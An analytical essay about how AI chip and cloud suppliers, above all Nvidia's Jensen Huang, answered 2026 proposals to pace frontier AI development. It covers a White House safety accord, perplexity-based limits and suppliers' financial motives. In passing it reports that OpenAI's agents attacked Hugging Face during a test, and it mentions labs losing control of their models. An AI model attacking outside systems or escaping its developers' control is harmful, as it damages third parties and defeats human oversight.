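Leaders at SpaceX and Google, two companies that rent computing to Anthropic, backed a proposal that might reduce Anthropic's future orders. News coverage mostly treated Musk, who runs SpaceX, as the head of a rival lab rather than as a supplier.

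Both companies also train their own models, so their support is less surprising. An agreed limit would still slow the growth of Google's cloud business, but Hassabis runs the lab, and his support doesn't commit the people who sell Google's cloud services.

Silence from companies like Oracle and AEP is harder to interpret. Oracle's largest contract is with OpenAI, whose chief executive had just endorsed a slower pace. Attacking the idea would have meant arguing with its most important customer and reminding investors how much Oracle depends on that customer's growth. A utility like AEP had less reason to speak, because none of Amodei's steps would stop a data center from connecting to the grid. Any of these companies may also have complained privately.

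### Huang's week

Huang made his main public statements within about five days. He spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay and a bad one for chip shares. He said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt they were out of control. He also praised Coxon's courage and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously, but he thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

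About a day later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, on a stage that Amodei had used earlier. He told the audience, "We don't need any new laws," and urged them to run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). By September 18 he was telling CBS that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. He called predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

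In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) says Huang reversed his position. Huang made the earlier remark in September, not August, so any reversal took four days. He may not have reversed his position, because someone can consistently believe that a company that has lost control of its models should stop and that everyone else should go as fast as possible. Huang never supported an arrangement in which companies that felt perfectly in control would also slow down.

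That distinction suits Nvidia, which would lose almost nothing from a pause at one troubled lab but a good deal of growth from a limit on all labs.

Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Huang didn't think companies should release unsafe products in order to move quickly. This is a sensible rule for a chipmaker, whose products can't do much harm before anyone buys them, but it works less well for AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a rule about when to release a product would not have prevented that.

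Huang's estimate of zero doesn't really answer Amodei either. Amodei's most immediate worry was that a swarm of agents might do enormous damage within a year, which could happen without the world ending. Someone could therefore agree with Huang about 2030 and still want the labs to slow down.

### Trump on the speakerphone

During Huang's appearance at the All-In Summit, President Trump phoned him, and Huang put the call on speaker for the audience. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax". He said the push to slow down might come from political opponents or China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He also complained about states that refused data center permits, and called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

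News outlets differed on how far Huang agreed with Trump. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, reported that he agreed, whereas Dina wrote that he did not adopt the word "hoax". The two accounts are compatible, since Huang clearly agreed with Trump's general point without using that word. He told the president "you saw through all of that", a reply that PC Gamer quotes in its headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*.

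Most of the evidence suggests that Trump already held the view he expressed on the call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, rather than adopting it under Nvidia's influence. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and told the Justice Department to fight state AI laws that December. He also had his own reasons to want more data centers, which were supporting economic growth seven weeks before an election. On the call, Trump made the argument and Huang agreed. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) describes the two men's rejection of AI "doomerism" as increasingly clear, which fits a position that had developed over time.

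Huang might still have influenced Trump earlier, in private. He had persuaded, or helped to persuade, the president to allow H200 sales to China. But the government changed its chip export policy after Huang argued for the change, and its position on slowing AI down shows no similar shift. Administration officials had also shown in June that they would act on a safety concern raised by a supplier's chief executive. Huang's main contribution in September was probably to make Trump's claim that the risk was a hoax look more respectable, because the head of the world's most valuable company was agreeing with him on stage.

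### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump hosted technology executives for lunch. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

According to press reports summarized in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord and Huang helped win the labs' support for it. Just after the executives agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. The group then went outside and stood with Trump in front of reporters.

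Huang was recruiting other companies, including some that disagreed with him, to back a text that the president could support. This is the best example from 2026 of a supplier organizing a joint response on AI safety. The text appears to overlap with the first of Amodei's steps and to leave out the second, the limit on speed. Companies that sign a voluntary accord can later cite it as a reason Congress doesn't need to pass a law, though it isn't known whether Huang had this in mind.

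The accord is much weaker evidence that suppliers were working with each other. Huang recruited labs, which are his customers, and two of the largest suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. Amodei was also pleased with at least part of the result. In November he cited the accord as support for embedding evaluators across the industry, which he probably would not have done if he thought Huang had used it to defeat him.

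Huang also led a campaign to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", which Trump made the executive branch's preferred term. Huang was still getting used to the phrase himself. After saying "AI" by mistake on a White House panel, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this." He may therefore have been following the president's lead rather than influencing him.

### The proposals of November and December

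In November, Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

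The same essay calls for the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Those controls would cost Nvidia money much sooner than a speed limit would, because an export ban removes a whole country's orders at once, while a limit on the pace of progress might reduce orders over several years. Huang therefore had a reason to resist Amodei's program even if he thought the speed limits would be harmless.

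On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going past a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability improves to one in five. Under a limit, labs could not go below a certain score until they had shown adequate safeguards.

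Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last objection matters to suppliers because reinforcement learning runs on the same chips. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on teaching models to predict text and $10 billion on reinforcement learning. If a perplexity limit leads it to move $4 billion from text prediction to reinforcement learning, the model improves in a different way and the chipmaker's sales don't change. Sales would fall only if the lab couldn't find a good use for the money. A perplexity limit could therefore constrain AI and still cost Nvidia very little.

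No supplier appears to have answered either proposal by December 5. That was only five days after the first proposal and one day after the second, so the lack of a response is weak evidence of suppliers' views. Huang testified to the Senate on December 3, but the hearing was mainly about chip exports.

### Does money explain the answers?

The answers roughly follow the suppliers' financial interests. An agreed limit would slow Nvidia's growth, and Huang opposed one. Microsoft would also grow more slowly but would have more cash to spare, and Nadella gave the calls a qualified welcome. The two suppliers whose leaders clearly supported the calls both have their own labs, which might gain on Anthropic.

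Oracle and CoreWeave have more to lose from slower growth than Nvidia does, relative to their size, but they don't appear to have objected. Mancur Olson's theory of collective action offers one explanation, since the largest member of a group often does the work of securing a benefit that all members share. If Huang was willing to argue against a slowdown on national television, Oracle could benefit without annoying OpenAI. AMD's silence also fits. This explanation is plausible but too convenient, because it can explain both speech and silence as self-interest.

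An executive can reject a slowdown without having any chips to sell. Zuckerberg has largely dismissed the same warnings as Huang, although Meta buys AI chips. Slower progress might well have saved Meta money, and its shares rose on the morning when Nvidia's fell. Zuckerberg may still have had an interest in opposing a limit, since it might have stopped Meta from catching up with the leading labs.

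### Sincere disagreement

Huang may simply think Amodei is wrong. In June 2025, long before anyone proposed a limit that might affect Nvidia's orders, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. But Nvidia already earned most of its money from AI by then, so financial interest could also explain his consistency.

Amodei and Huang disagree mainly about what extra time would achieve. Amodei thinks today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn how dangerous behavior arises, and that this research needs time to catch up. He says he saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to study in this way. Huang thinks companies can develop AI both quickly and safely. Evidence about how fast safety research is advancing would help settle the disagreement, and neither man's financial position is evidence about that.

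It would be much easier to believe that Huang was arguing from his view of the risks if he took a position that hurt Nvidia's business, such as supporting a limit on training after another serious accident, or if he kept opposing a limit that would clearly increase Nvidia's sales. Telling companies to pause if they lose control is weaker evidence, because very few would ever say that they had.

### Rules that favor the leaders

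Nadella objected to who would be in charge. The critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar problem. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that a coordinated approach would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, which a company in fourth place could take to mean that it would be kept there.

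Suppliers have a particular reason to worry about two or three labs controlling the frontier, because with so few large customers, they would have less power to bargain over the price of computing. Microsoft would have even more at stake, because it sells other labs' models and is trying to build competitive ones itself.

The fear of control by a few companies supports Nadella's position better than Huang's. Someone with that fear can ask for a public regulator whose rules apply to everyone. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Huang wanted no new laws, which would leave the largest labs to make these decisions themselves.

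### Were the labs trying to spend less?

The labs' motives are open to suspicion too, since they might want an agreement to slow down purely to spend less on computing. Suppose two labs each have $50 billion of sales and can each spend an extra $20 billion on computing to get ahead. If only one spends the money, it takes $30 billion of sales from the other.

| | Lab A keeps | Lab B keeps | Suppliers get |
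|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $30 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| Only A races | $60 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Neither races | $50 billion | $50 billion | nothing extra |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer an agreement not to race, which would save them a combined $40 billion and cost their suppliers the same amount. In this simple case, suppliers profit because their customers can't trust each other.

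The real labs have much less to gain from a slowdown in the short term, because they have already promised to buy so much. If a slowdown reduced Anthropic's sales growth, for example, the company would find it harder to pay for its existing contracts. Amodei also published his essay about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a company normally wants investors to expect the fastest possible growth.

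OpenAI has a stronger motive to seek an excuse to buy less computing, since it still loses money. But in July, the month when Altman spoke of the need to slow down, OpenAI sharply raised its estimate of its future computing bill, which suggests it was not looking for such an excuse.
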